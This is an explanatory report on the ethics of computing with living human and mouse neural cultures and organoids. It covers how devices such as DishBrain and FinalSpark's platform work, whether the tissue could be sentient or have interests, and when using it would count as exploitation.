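# The ethics of computing with living neural tissue that may be conscious: use as a tool, ownership and exploitation

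## How does a computer made of living neurons work?

A biological computer is a device in which living cells do part of the information processing and electronics do the rest. This report concerns devices that use neurons, most of them human. Laboratories grow the neurons from stem cells and keep them alive on a chip that can both stimulate them and record their activity. Two companies lead a small field. Cortical Labs, in Melbourne, sells a machine called the CL1 and gives customers access to it over the internet. FinalSpark, in Vevey, Switzerland, lets outside researchers run remote experiments on tissue in its laboratory. The companies' users study how neurons process information, test drugs on them, and investigate whether living tissue could one day do some computing with less energy than silicon.

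Computers made of living neurons raise ethical questions because people and other animals feel by means of neurons, and scientists do not agree on what it takes for a mass of neurons to feel anything. The operator of such a computer stimulates the tissue for hours at a time and replaces it when it dies. Whether any of that could be wrong depends partly on what the tissue is and what it does, so the engineering comes first.

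### From a blood sample to a working chip

Brett Kagan, a co-founder of Cortical Labs, says in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* that a technician takes a little blood or skin from a donor, isolates suitable cells and turns them into stem cells. Spichak (2026) explains in *Biocomputing* that a bath of chemical factors returns the cells to a pluripotent state, meaning that they can become almost any type of cell. Because the stem cells keep dividing, one small sample can supply neurons indefinitely. Both human cell lines in DishBrain, the company's best-known experiment, came from the foreskin tissue of newborn boys.

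Next the laboratory prompts the stem cells to become neurons of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes two methods used for DishBrain. The first imitates the chemical signals of normal development. Those cells took about a month to be ready for the chip, and widespread firing began only around day 80. The second switches on a single gene and produced active neurons in two to three and a half weeks. The team placed roughly a million cells on each chip, where they formed dense connections with one another.

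The chip is a multielectrode array, a surface covered with tiny metal electrodes. Each electrode can deliver a small electrical pulse to nearby cells or detect the voltage change when a neuron fires, called a spike. The software sends information to the culture by varying which electrodes pulse, how strongly and how often. It then counts the spikes at each electrode and applies a rule to the counts, such as interpreting more activity in one area than another as "left". Because the neurons also fire without input, the software has to separate responses from background activity.

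The system often forms a closed loop, in which the culture's activity changes something in a real or simulated environment and the culture receives the result as new stimulation. DishBrain took about five milliseconds to get from a spike to the next stimulation pulse.

The cells constantly need warmth, food, the right mixture of gases and removal of their waste. The DishBrain team kept its cultures at 36°C and replaced half of the liquid around them every two days. The cells did not survive test sessions of more than an hour and a half, probably because their activity warmed the liquid and it evaporated. The CL1 has its life support built into one box. According to Kagan, it holds about 800,000 neurons and keeps them alive for up to six months. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026), gives a figure of eight million neurons, which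 may be an error. The neurons themselves may use little power, but the same survey puts the CL1's total draw at just under a kilowatt, while a human brain uses 20 watts and has some 100,000 times as many neurons.

When the culture dies, it has to be replaced. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter et al., 2024) reports that over four years FinalSpark changed the tissue on its arrays more than 250 times and used over 1,000 pieces of it. At first a piece lasted a few hours. The best now last 100 days, and a replacement interrupts the service for about an hour. Anything the old tissue had learned is lost, because it was stored in the connections among those particular cells and no one knows how to copy them.

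### Flat layers, organoids and other materials

A neural culture is any living neural tissue outside a body. Of the two companies' best-known cultures, DishBrain was a flat layer, while FinalSpark's are neural organoids, small three-dimensional tissues that organise themselves to resemble part of a developing brain. FinalSpark's organoids are balls about half a millimetre across. They take about twelve weeks to mature and contain the supporting cells of a real brain as well as neurons. Research on computing with such tissue has been called organoid intelligence since 2023.

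Organoids have no blood vessels, so their tissue starts to die before they can grow large. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) gives an upper limit of about 100,000 cells and describes an early embryonic brain as the closest natural comparison. Organoids also vary considerably, even when grown under identical conditions. Writers often confuse organoids with flat cultures; Spichak, for example, calls DishBrain a "2D brain organoid". The difference matters morally because an argument based on an organoid's likeness to a developing brain does not apply to a flat sheet of cells with no brain-like architecture.

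The neurons also come from different species. Schottlender and colleagues date the first dissociated neural culture to 1974, which used 400 neurons from a chick embryo, and the first link between neural tissue and a robot to 2000, which used cells from a lamprey. Rodent neurons dominated for years because human ones were hard to get. Stem cells removed that obstacle and also changed the ethical concerns. The DishBrain researchers killed pregnant mice and dissected the embryos to get mouse neurons, but they got human neurons without killing anyone. Using human cells does, however, raise the question of what the donor is owed.

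Researchers also compute with biological material that contains no neurons, such as strands of DNA, enzymes, and bacteria with engineered genes. These systems are also called "biocomputing", but they otherwise have little in common with computers made of neurons. Nobody has a reason to suspect that a test tube of enzymes feels anything, except reasons that would apply equally to other biological material without neurons.

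### DishBrain and the game of Pong

Jordan and colleagues use the formula O = T(I, S) to explain why living neural networks are difficult to program. The output O depends on the input I and the network's internal settings S, through some function T. An engineer can program an artificial neural network in software by adjusting S until the output is right. In living tissue, no one can set the individual values of S, and T is unknown and changes from day to day, so researchers have to stimulate the tissue in a way that makes it change itself.

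Kagan and colleagues tried this with a simplified version of Pong, the arcade game in which a player moves a paddle to hit a bouncing ball. Eight electrodes supplied the input. The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which electrodes pulsed, and the pulse rate rose from 4 per second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 when it reached the paddle. Every ten milliseconds, the software counted spikes in fixed "motor regions" elsewhere on the chip. More activity in one set of regions moved the paddle up, and more in the other set moved it down. The cells' natural arrangement did not favour this assignment, so a culture that came to hit the ball more often must have reorganised its firing.

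The main experiment included 399 sessions of about twenty minutes each, 138 with human cultures and 101 with mouse cultures. The controls were 80 sessions with chips that held liquid but no cells, 42 in which living cultures moved the paddle but received no signals about the game, and 38 in which random noise in a computer moved the paddle. The researchers compared the average number of hits before a miss in the first five minutes with the average in the remaining fifteen. Only the cultures that received the game's signals improved, and in the later period they did better than every control group. Human cultures began worse than the chips without cells and ended slightly ahead of the mouse cultures.

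The cultures did not play Pong well. The scoring counted anything over three hits in a row as a "long rally". Their advantage was also less consistent on other measures. Late in the session, for example, the mouse cultures still missed the opening serve about as often as a chip without cells. The researchers found no robust learning from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start afresh each session. The researchers did not randomise the sessions or blind themselves to the condition while testing, though they blinded the later analysis where they could.

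The modest improvement within a session seems to have happened in the tissue, because in the main experiment the electrode layout was fixed and no learning algorithm adjusted how the cells' activity moved the paddle. The software ran the game, translated ball positions into pulses and turned spikes into movement. It also used a multiplier to even out the motor regions, since a lopsided culture would otherwise have driven the paddle straight into a corner. During pilot work, an algorithm tried several electrode layouts, and the team kept the one it selected most often. An earlier version of the read-out had also counted the system's own pulses as neural activity, so the team changed it to ignore all readings whenever the system sent a pulse. None of the later demonstrations separates the tissue's contribution from the software's as clearly.

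### What the cells receive after a hit or a miss

The training signal was purely electrical. After a hit, all eight input electrodes pulsed together at 75 millivolts, 100 times a second, for a tenth of a second, and the game continued. After a miss, the culture received 150-millivolt pulses, five a second for four seconds, at random electrodes and times. Then, after a pause of about four seconds, the ball set off again in a random direction. The researchers estimated that the stronger pulse was enough to make a neuron fire whatever state it was in.

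The thinking behind this came from the free energy principle, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors, developed. It holds that a living system behaves so as to keep its sensory input predictable. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, a review with Kagan among its authors, set out the mathematics. Let o be the signal that arrives, s the hidden state of the world behind it, and q(s) the system's current estimate of that state. The free energy is

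F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − log p(o).

The first term measures how far the estimate lies from the best one available given the signal, and it is never negative. The second is the "surprise", which grows as the signal becomes less probable under the system's internal model. A system can lower F by revising its estimate or by acting to make the signals easier to predict, as hitting the ball does in Pong. In reinforcement learning, the more familiar method for training software to act, the designer assigns a number to each outcome and the program learns to maximize the total. On the free energy account, by contrast, the system can learn from noise after a miss, without anyone assigning a reward.

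A follow-up of 486 sessions tested whether the noise mattered. One group of cultures got the usual signals. A second group got silence in place of both signals, but the ball still restarted at random after a miss. A third group got no feedback, and the ball kept bouncing after a miss. Only the cultures with the usual signals improved significantly over the session. The cultures that got silence did worse than this group but better than the group with no feedback. This fits the theory, since a random restart is also unpredictable.

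Not all the evidence fits this explanation, because silence raised the disorder of the cells' own firing at least as much as noise did. Kagan and colleagues call their results supportive but not conclusive. They also mention a simpler explanation, in which regular pulses strengthen the connections that were active at the time and irregular pulses disrupt them. That explanation doesn't involve predictions or dislikes. Journalists who describe the noise as punishment are using a metaphor, and people disagree about whether it could ever be literally true.

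FinalSpark has tried a signal closer to an ordinary reward, using dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps brains learn from rewards. Jordan and colleagues added dopamine to the liquid around an organoid in a "caged" form, locked inside a larger molecule that ultraviolet light breaks open. Their program sent the same pulses through the eight electrodes 240 times over five hours. Each time, it counted the spikes that followed and switched on the light for 800 milliseconds if the count had gone up. The goal was a stronger response to the same stimulus, whereas DishBrain's cultures played a game in which they had to act on a changing environment.

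The spike count did tend to rise, but a single run without a comparison group cannot show that the dopamine caused it, as Jordan and colleagues point out. They meant to show what the platform could do. The two methods still deserve separate ethical consideration. Someone who worries about DishBrain's noise has to explain why unpredictability should feel bad to a sheet of cells. FinalSpark uses dopamine, which has a known role in animal motivation, but in an animal it acts within circuits that a half-millimetre ball of tissue may not have.

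### Braille letters, Doom and a robot dog

Later demonstrations look more impressive, but it is harder to tell what the cells contribute. The Braille experiment is the most instructive because its designers measured the cells' contribution. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026), in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, slid a touch sensor over the 26 letters ten times at each of five depths, producing 1,300 recordings. They divided the sensor's surface into eight regions and turned the activity in each into a train of pulses for one electrode under a FinalSpark organoid. They then counted the resulting spikes for half a second. A support vector machine, a standard program that learns to sort data into categories, predicted the letter from the counts.

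With the counts from one organoid, the program was right about 61% of the time on average, compared with just under 4% for random guessing. With the counts from three organoids side by side, it reached 83%. Liu and colleagues also gave the same program the pulse settings directly, with no organoid involved, and it scored 82%. The pulses already contained the information and the program did the sorting, so these scores don't show that organoids can read Braille. A single organoid lost a good part of the information in the pulses.

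The researchers value the organoids for their resistance to noise. When they corrupted half of the channels, the three-organoid system scored between 68% and 83%, depending on the kind of corruption, and the direct method between 55% and 67%. The comparison is less favourable than it looks because they added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so no organoid filtered anything out. Three overlapping sets of readings are harder to spoil than one set of settings. The experiment also had no feedback loop, and Liu and colleagues say that it does not test whether organoids learn.

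Cortical Labs' version of the shooting game Doom came out of a hackathon with Stanford University in 2026. According to Scientific American, 200,000 human neurons on a chip steered a character through corridors and fired at enemies, though they played clumsily and the character died often. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, had paired the cells with a standard learning algorithm, and the pair did better than the algorithm alone. This suggests that the cells contributed something, but it does not show that they learned, because an algorithm might also benefit from tissue that only transforms its signals in some fixed and useful way. The program in the Braille experiment, for example, identified letters using untrained organoids. Running the same algorithm with the cells' output shuffled, or with a culture whose connections could not change, would help separate these possibilities.

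Later in 2026, the company demonstrated a robot dog that a culture guided to a target on a simple map. A program translated the cells' activity into commands, according to Infobae's *Crean un perro robot controlado por neuronas humanas vivas* (2026), and Kagan called the result a simple demonstration. The neurons presumably had nothing to do with moving the legs. Techno-Science's *A robot dog guided by living human neurons* notes that the device depends heavily on conventional electronics.

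In a related study with the Honda Research Institute Europe, the culture guided a simulated agent across a grid towards a reward. The researchers tested nearly 1,300 combinations of signals over more than 4,000 hours of interaction. With some settings, the system improved over repeated trials and overtook the computer programs used for comparison. If researchers pick the best of 1,300 settings, though, some of the success comes from the search, and a fair test would run those settings again on fresh cultures. The study had not yet passed peer review, according to UA.News' *Robot dog with a chip based on living neurons created in Australia*, and the researchers concede that the technology is neither fast nor efficient.

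### Sentience, interests and moral status

Sentience, in ethics, is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain or pleasure, that are good or bad for the one who has them. It does not require language or any idea of oneself, since a mouse can be in pain without either. Kagan and colleagues used the word in a much weaker sense, to mean "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A culture can meet that definition without feeling anything, and other scientists objected to the choice of word.

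A being's interests are the things that can go well or badly from its own point of view. A car needs oil, but running out is bad for the owner, not for the car. A dog with a thorn in its paw has its own interest in getting rid of it. A neural culture needs nutrients, but it is much less clear whether going without them would be bad for the culture itself.

A being has moral status if it is owed consideration for its own sake. Someone who kicks a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well as the neighbour, but a car can't be wronged in this way. On a common view, any sentient being has interests, and any being with interests has some moral status, though perhaps not the same status as a person. Philosophers disagree about whether something without sentience can have interests, or can have moral status for some other reason.

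Learning differs from all three. A system learns when experience changes its behaviour so that it does better by some measure, whether or not it feels anything. The support vector machine in the Braille experiment learned to tell 26 letters apart, and no one supposes that its mistakes bothered it. When people ask whether his neurons like Doom, Kagan makes the same comparison, saying that one might as well ask whether a computer likes the reward function in its training program. Pulses that strengthen some connections between neurons in a dish and weaken others could likewise improve their play at Pong without any conscious experience.

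A culture is less obviously without feeling than a sorting program, because it is made of the same kind of cell that produces feeling in animals. Talavera and Ulmann report that some researchers consider neither learning nor complex activity by itself a sign of consciousness. They name one well-known exception to this view, integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system combines information. On their reading, the theory would make such cultures conscious to some degree, but they add that other scientists dispute whether it applies to tissue in a dish. A culture that never improves at any game might still feel something, since a feeling would not necessarily affect how the culture moves a paddle.

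## Could a neural culture used for computing have interests?

Anything that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, whether it is a person, a mouse or a layer of cells on a chip. Most of the debate about biological computers is therefore about whether the tissue in them can feel anything. Some philosophers think that anything with goals has interests, even if it feels nothing. If they are right, a culture that improves at Pong might already have interests.

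### From feeling to interests

The usual argument that a neural culture could have interests starts with pain, which feels bad to whoever has it. What feels bad to a being is bad for that being, at least while the feeling lasts, even if nobody else knows or cares. So a being that can feel pain has an interest in avoiding it. The argument doesn't depend on intelligence or species, so it would apply equally to mouse neurons and human neurons if both felt pain.

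People often make the further claim that a thing without feelings has no interests. Goddard, Tomaskovic-Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, report that many philosophers treat subjective experience as the minimum for moral concern. This claim matters a great deal in practice because it lets an operator throw away a worn-out culture without moral qualms. It is also easier to dispute. A man whose friends secretly mock him seems worse off than he believes, though he never feels the harm. But he is sentient, so his case doesn't show that something that never feels anything could be badly off.

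Consciousness alone is not enough for the argument from pain either, because the experience has to feel good or bad, or be "valenced", as Birch (2024) puts it in *The Edge of Sentience*. A culture might in principle have some dim experience that felt neither good nor bad. It would then be conscious, but the argument would not show that it had interests.

### Could having goals be enough?

On the rival view, things go well for an agent when it achieves its goals and badly when it fails, whatever it feels. The view has some appeal because much of what people want for themselves isn't a feeling. A woman who wants to finish a book would not accept a pill that gave her only the satisfaction of having finished it. If finishing is good for her because she wants it, perhaps a being that wanted things without feeling anything could also benefit from getting them.

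The difficulty is to say what counts as a goal. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, discuss the thermostat, which adjusts its output to reach a set temperature. Most people would not call it an agent, and presumably even fewer think that a cold room is bad for it. The paper proposes a condition that any agent must meet, which concerns how a system transforms information. Let I be the input at time t, R the output and ε a random error. In the simplest systems

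R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t),

so the output is just a scaled copy of the input. In the next class

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t),

where T can reshape the input irreversibly but never changes itself. In the third class, T changes as a result of the system's own earlier activity, and only systems of this kind could be agents.

A neural culture presumably qualifies, since its activity alters its connections. So does a lot of ordinary software while it is being trained. The borders between the classes also look blurred, because the paper puts classical on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in the second. Kagan and colleagues call their condition necessary but not sufficient, and add that two systems with the same informational properties may still differ in moral status. They do not argue that agency gives a system interests.

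DishBrain's goal is hard to identify even if one accepts the rival view. The experimenters wanted rallies, but on the free energy account, the culture was keeping its input predictable, and hitting the ball happened to do that. If predictable input were the goal, a steady pulse with no game would serve it better. A system with a goal should, we can reasonably expect, at least pursue the same end by another route when the usual one is blocked. The DishBrain experiments did not test for this, and until someone does, the goal seems to belong to the people who built the game.

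### The dispute over DishBrain's "sentience"

In their 2022 paper on DishBrain, Kagan and colleagues concluded that a layer of cortical neurons could display "intelligent and sentient behavior". Thirty researchers signed a reply in the same journal. Their paper, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), contrasted the enthusiastic press coverage with a widespread negative reaction among scientists. According to *Neural organoids*, a British report published by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in May 2026, the researchers objected that such terms lack scientific support and could mislead the public.

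The DishBrain team denied that it had tried to oversell its work. In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had meant the word "sentience" to be deflationary. In the literature on the free energy principle, familiar words have thin technical meanings, so that a "belief" is a probability distribution. They pointed out that the peer-reviewed version of the paper defined the term, and suggested that future papers include glossaries. They also reported that less than 9% of the response to their work had been negative, but a favourable response does not show that the word was not misleading.

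The team's definition requires only adaptive responsiveness, which is too broad to tell us much. Birch notes that probably every living cell would meet it, including the cells of brain-dead people. The philosopher Kelly Arenson similarly objects in *Navigating the Ethics and Ontology of Human Neuron-Microchip Biocomputers*, on the Blog of the APA, that her blood pressure monitor also responds to "impressions" of her body. Scientists can define a term as they like, but the team put this one in the paper's title, where readers saw it without the definition.

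The two sides disagree less about the tissue than the exchange suggests. Arenson quotes a 2022 interview in which Kagan stressed that his team did not mean consciousness. So no one in this dispute claims that the experiment showed a culture feeling anything, and agreeing on terms would not tell us whether a culture feels anything.

### What present cultures lack

Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore when making decisions that affect the system. The evidence must also be rich enough to show what might harm the system and what precautions could help. He calls a system an "investigation priority" if it does not yet meet this standard but further research could plausibly show that it does, and if people already treat it in ways that might then call for precautions. He counts all adult vertebrates,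 octopuses, crabs and adult insects as candidates, and nematode worms as investigation priorities.

Small size is the weakest objection to the idea that a neural culture could have interests, though it is the first to come up. DishBrain had roughly as many neurons as a bee's brain. Birch also describes studies in which five-day-old zebrafish larvae, whose brains have only about 100,000 neurons, showed many of the pain-related behaviours of adult fish. Anyone who rules out interests in a culture simply because it is small would have to rule them out in bees and zebrafish larvae too.

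Birch is sceptical about present organoids because they, like flat cultures, have nothing comparable to the specialised parts of a bee's brain that work together to control a body. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Organoids*, find that organoids mainly reproduce early states of development and lack extensive connections. Goddard and colleagues compare them to the brain of an embryo at nine or ten weeks. Birch would treat a human fetus as a sentience candidate from the start of the second trimester, a few weeks later. The comparison is rough, because an organoid can live for many months without passing through the stages of a whole brain, but on this evidence organoids have not reached even this cautious threshold.

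The lack of a blood supply matters only because it keeps the tissue from growing or maturing very far. Nothing suggests that feeling itself requires blood vessels. This objection will weaken as engineers find other ways to feed the tissue. Wang and colleagues report that chips that pump nutrients through organoids already prevent the core from dying and improve survival, though no one has yet reproduced a working circulation.

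Having no body makes a neural culture less likely to be sentient, because without sense organs the tissue receives almost none of the input that normally shapes a brain. It also makes pain harder to detect. Goddard and colleagues point out that a culture has no face or limbs, so there is no practical way to look for the signs by which we recognise pain in an animal. The absence of those signs is therefore not evidence that the culture is comfortable.

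Ordinary cultures of cortical neurons have no pain pathway, because they contain no receptors that respond to injury and no spinal cord to carry the signal. This is a good reason to doubt that they feel pain in the usual way, but a weaker reason to doubt that they feel anything unpleasant. Birch stresses that sentience covers more than pain. Distress and frustration, for example, need not start with an injury.

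The Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded that neural organoids and similar models cannot currently become sentient, even in a rudimentary form, and described this as a broad scientific consensus. It also admits that scientists do not agree on the hallmarks of sentience. These statements are compatible, since one can know that three grains of sand are not a heap without knowing how many grains make one. But the Council's confidence depends on setting aside theories that put the threshold for sentience close to zero. In *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026) call the debate over organoid consciousness highly speculative and complain that it draws attention away from more immediate ethical problems.

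### Oscillations, light and a pathway for pain

The worry about organoids comes from several experiments that weaken these objections. Neurons in an organoid fire spontaneously, sometimes in rhythm. Trujillo and colleagues (2019) recorded "nested" oscillations, in which faster rhythms occur within slower ones, in organoids modelled on the cortex. Boyd (2024), in *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture*, recounts that simpler balls of neurons did not produce them, so the internal arrangement of the cells seems to matter. A separate team found theta oscillations, a slower rhythm also found in the primate cortex, in unstimulated organoids with none of the cortex's six layers.

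Such rhythms drew attention because they occur in the working brains of animals from flies to humans. They show that the cells have formed a network that coordinates its own activity. But the brain also has rhythms in dreamless sleep and under anaesthetic, so a rhythm by itself is poor evidence of feeling.

In other experiments, organoids have received signals from outside. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites a 2017 study in which organoids connected with retinal tissue responded to light. An organoid therefore need not be as isolated as the argument about the missing body assumes, although the response doesn't show that the organoids saw anything, since a light-sensitive switch also responds to light.

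Researchers can also fuse organoids that model different regions into an "assembloid". In one, stimulating a piece of cortex made a piece of muscle twitch. In 2025 Kim and colleagues joined four organoids to reproduce the route that touch and pain signals take from sensory neurons through the spinal cord to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and then to the cortex.

Activity along this route can occur without pain. Nociception is the detection and transmission of signals about harm, and it can happen without any feeling. During surgery under general anaesthetic, signals still travel up the patient's nerves and spinal cord, but the patient feels nothing. The nematode worm, with fewer than 400 neurons, also has nociception, and Birch does not consider that enough to make it a sentience candidate. The assembloid reproduces the wiring as far as the cortex, which is another immature organoid,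 but nobody understands what turns the signal into pain.

Still, one reason for ruling out pain, the lack of a pain pathway, does not apply to this assembloid. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics lists replicating pain responses as one research aim that might make an organoid more likely to become a sentience candidate. DishBrain's cells were cortical neurons without such a pathway, so the finding is relevant to devices somebody might build, not to DishBrain itself.

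### What theories of consciousness imply

Of the theories of consciousness, integrated information theory most readily implies that neural tissue is conscious. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that the whole carries information beyond what its parts carry separately. The cells in a flat culture constantly affect one another, so the culture would have at least a trace of consciousness, and an organoid might have more. Connecting the organoid to a computer would not necessarily increase its consciousness, because the theory's proponents hold that ordinary digital hardware integrates very little information. Training might increase it by changing the connections within the tissue.

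Researchers have tried to measure consciousness with the perturbational complexity index, which scores how complex the brain's response to a pulse is. Fully conscious people score high, and the score falls as anaesthesia deepens. Boyd reports that cultures of cortical cells also have positive scores, high enough to suggest a non-negligible level of consciousness if taken at face value. But the scores did not change when researchers added stimulants that should have raised them, and critics say that sediment could also get a positive score. The index works well for comparing states of the human brain, but that gives us little reason to trust it for cultures, where no one can check the score against what the subject reports.

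Even if the theory is right, it implies only that the culture has some experience. A defender of the culture's interests would need a further argument to show that the experience feels good or bad.

A neural culture is a much weaker candidate for consciousness under global workspace theory. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems, such as those for memory, planning and speech, so that all of them can use it at once. A flat culture has no such systems. An organoid in a closed loop gets its own output back as input, but that doesn't broadcast the information to many systems. An assembloid of many different regions might come closer. Because the theory describes what a system does and not what it is made of, software might also supply the missing parts. A hybrid could then become a candidate chiefly because of its programs,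 with the neurons as a minor component.

According to other scientists, including Björn Merker and Jaak Panksepp, feeling depends on a region below the cortex, the midbrain, which is the upper part of the brainstem. Merker thinks feeling requires a central unit that models the animal and its surroundings and steers the whole body according to its needs. Birch takes such theories seriously enough to propose a "brainstem rule", under which an organoid is a sentience candidate if it grows or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. An artificial device that did the same job would also suffice. He imagines someone connecting an organoid to the living brainstem of a mouse. Meeting the rule is sufficient but not necessary, so an organoid could also qualify in some other way.

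A flat culture does not meet Birch's rule, and neither does an organoid in an ordinary closed loop. The CL1 keeps its cells warm and fed, but this does not regulate their arousal. In 2025, however, Kshirsagar and colleagues described organoids that come closer, because they combine cerebral tissue with tissue modelled on the midbrain and hindbrain. Having the right kinds of cells is not enough to meet the rule, since the brainstem has to work, but someone should probably check whether anything in these organoids begins to resemble a sleep-wake cycle.

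Some philosophers hold that sentience cannot develop without a body. On this view, a flat culture cannot become sentient on its own, and running it in a closed loop could change that only if a simulated body counts. The title of the DishBrain paper describes its neurons as "embodied in a simulated game-world", but controlling a Pong paddle is a very limited form of embodiment. An animal has to use its body to get food and stay alive, whereas DishBrain's cultures were fed on schedule regardless of how well they played.

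### Judging by the flow of information

Boyd thinks much of this debate has the wrong starting point, because nearly all the theories rest on studies of adults with typical brains who can say what they experience. Researchers then look in an organoid for whatever accompanies consciousness in those adults. But organoids grow differently depending on the method, so the same feature may not indicate the same thing in an organoid as in a brain. It is also hard to distinguish the relevant activity from the background, and an organoid might carry out a mental function through a structure that no human brain has. Researchers who look for similarities to human brains could therefore attribute consciousness to an organoid that lacks it, or miss consciousness that takes an unfamiliar form.

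He proposes examining how information moves through the tissue, using a theory by Barron and colleagues about how minds evolved. They describe five basic architectures, each of which allows mental abilities that the previous one could not support.

| Architecture | Found in | What it allows | Neural tissue in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Jellyfish, hydra | Getting used to a stimulus, or becoming more sensitive to it | Flat cultures resemble it in some ways |
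| Centralised | Nematode worms | Combining several senses, learning from context | Organoids in a closed loop might reach it |
| Recurrent | Insects | Working memory, selective attention, predicting errors | Not reported so far |
| Laminated | Mammals and birds | Many looping systems that work in parallel | Absent |
| Reflective | Humans | Redirecting one's own flow of information | Not expected for the foreseeable future |

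Boyd hypothesizes that sentience needs features of recurrent architecture. To be frustrated, a creature has to expect one thing and register that it got another, and this requires signals that loop back. If he is right, neither flat cultures nor present organoids are sentient. His scheme also fits Birch's list rather well, since both separate insects from nematodes. By that comparison, an organoid in a closed loop would belong with the nematodes, as something to investigate.

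DishBrain is hard to place in Boyd's scheme. According to the free energy account, a flat culture reduces its prediction errors, but Boyd puts flat cultures at the lowest level and error prediction two levels higher. Neurons in a flat culture also feed signals back to one another. Either such cultures do more than the lowest level implies, or "prediction" means much less in the free energy account than in Boyd's scheme. Finding out would require measuring how information flows through the tissue. Boyd suggests using electrode arrays and imaging, but he leaves open how to assign a particular organoid to an architecture.

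Critics may say that this approach still judges organoids by resemblance. Boyd replies that it generates testable predictions: if the tissue has architecture x, it should be capable of y. The reply is partly convincing. Worms and insects are a better comparison than adult humans, and experimenters could test a culture for working memory. But they could not test it for feeling in the same way. Inferring an insect-like capacity to feel from an insect-like flow of information still relies on resemblance, and Boyd says that data have yet to confirm the links he proposes.

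### Would a culture mind the noise?

Tissue used for computing receives structured input, and its activity affects what comes next, unlike that of an organoid in an incubator. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics suggests that this kind of connection may make the tissue more likely to be a sentience candidate. Boyd mentions evidence that cultures connected to virtual environments reach a state called criticality, which some neuroscientists consider important for attention and learning, and perhaps for consciousness. Flat cultures can also hold information briefly and separate mixed signals.

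Birch accepts sophisticated learning, attention and planning as evidence of sentience in animals. The learning in DishBrain's cultures was far simpler than the kind he means. They improved slightly within a session and began the next one without that improvement.

The training signal is a more serious concern. The culture changes its activity and as a result receives fewer bursts of noise, which looks like avoidance. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue in *Playing Brains* that, under the neuroscientific assumptions of DishBrain's creators, its design may risk causing artificial suffering. If sentient creatures work to avoid surprise, perhaps surprise feels bad to them, and DishBrain delivers four seconds of it after every miss.

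In the free energy principle, "surprise" is a technical term, as Kagan and colleagues emphasise in their reply to their critics. It measures only how improbable a signal is. A signal with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. A system can move towards lower surprise without feeling or disliking anything, just as a ball can roll downhill.

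Another problem is that the principle applies to living systems in general. If a tendency to reduce surprise were enough for dislike, a bacterium would suffer whenever its surroundings changed, and few people would accept that. Unpredictability isn't always unpleasant even for creatures that do have feelings. People enjoy not knowing how a film will end, for example. The mathematics therefore supports, at most, the claim that the tissue has a drive to reduce surprise. Someone who thinks that the noise hurts needs a further reason to believe that this drive comes with a feeling in this tissue.

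The culture's behaviour has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve feelings. The NESS (2022), a science blog, described the experiment as random firing that predictable stimulation reinforced whenever it happened to go in the right direction. This fits the DishBrain paper's alternative explanation, that the pulses simply strengthen or disrupt connections. This explanation doesn't rule out pain, because pain in animals also works through changes in connections. But the behaviour isn't good evidence of pain, because it can be explained without it.

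Arenson asks what change in behaviour would show that DishBrain was unhappy about losing, and whether it could have opted out of playing. Researchers could give a culture a way out, such as a pattern of firing that ends the session. But the culture might come to produce that pattern through the same strengthening of connections, without minding the game, and if it never produced the pattern, it might be unable to.

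Studies of fish suggest a better test. Birch describes an experiment in which goldfish had to risk an electric shock to reach food. Their choices depended on how strong they expected the shock to be and how long they had gone without eating. A reflex would not take hunger into account, so the fish seem to weigh the benefit of food against the harm of the shock. Researchers could try something similar on a culture by following one response with both noise and dopamine, varying the amount of each, and seeing whether the culture's behavior depends on the balance between them. They could then add a drug that dulls pain in animals and check whether the culture tolerates more noise while still learning normally. The DishBrain experiments included no such test. A positive result would not prove that the culture felt anything, but it would be much harder to explain as the mere strengthening of connections.

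## When would using such a system be exploitation?

If someone ran those tests and found a culture that did mind the noise, every missed ball would hurt it. That would not settle whether its operator was also exploiting it, because harm and exploitation can each occur without the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. A chess player who attacks a weak spot in her opponent's defence takes advantage of it, but not unfairly. The exploiter must also benefit. A hospital gains when its interns work long hours for low pay, but nobody gains when doctors insult medical students, so the insults are abuse rather than exploitation. Likewise, a technician who left the noise running by mistake would harm a sentient culture without exploiting it.

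Exploitation without harm is more puzzling. A man who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water may save her life, so she is far better off than if he had walked past. She is worse off only compared with buying it at a fair price.

Wertheimer (2014), in *Exploitation in Clinical Research*, sorts exploitation into two types. One is harmful and happens without consent, as when a Nazi doctor puts a prisoner in freezing water to see how long he lives. The other benefits both sides, and both agree to it, as when a passing driver asks $200 for two minutes' work pulling a car out of the snow. A sentient culture fits neither type neatly, because it can't consent but might still benefit if its operator treated it well. Small children and working animals are often in the same position.

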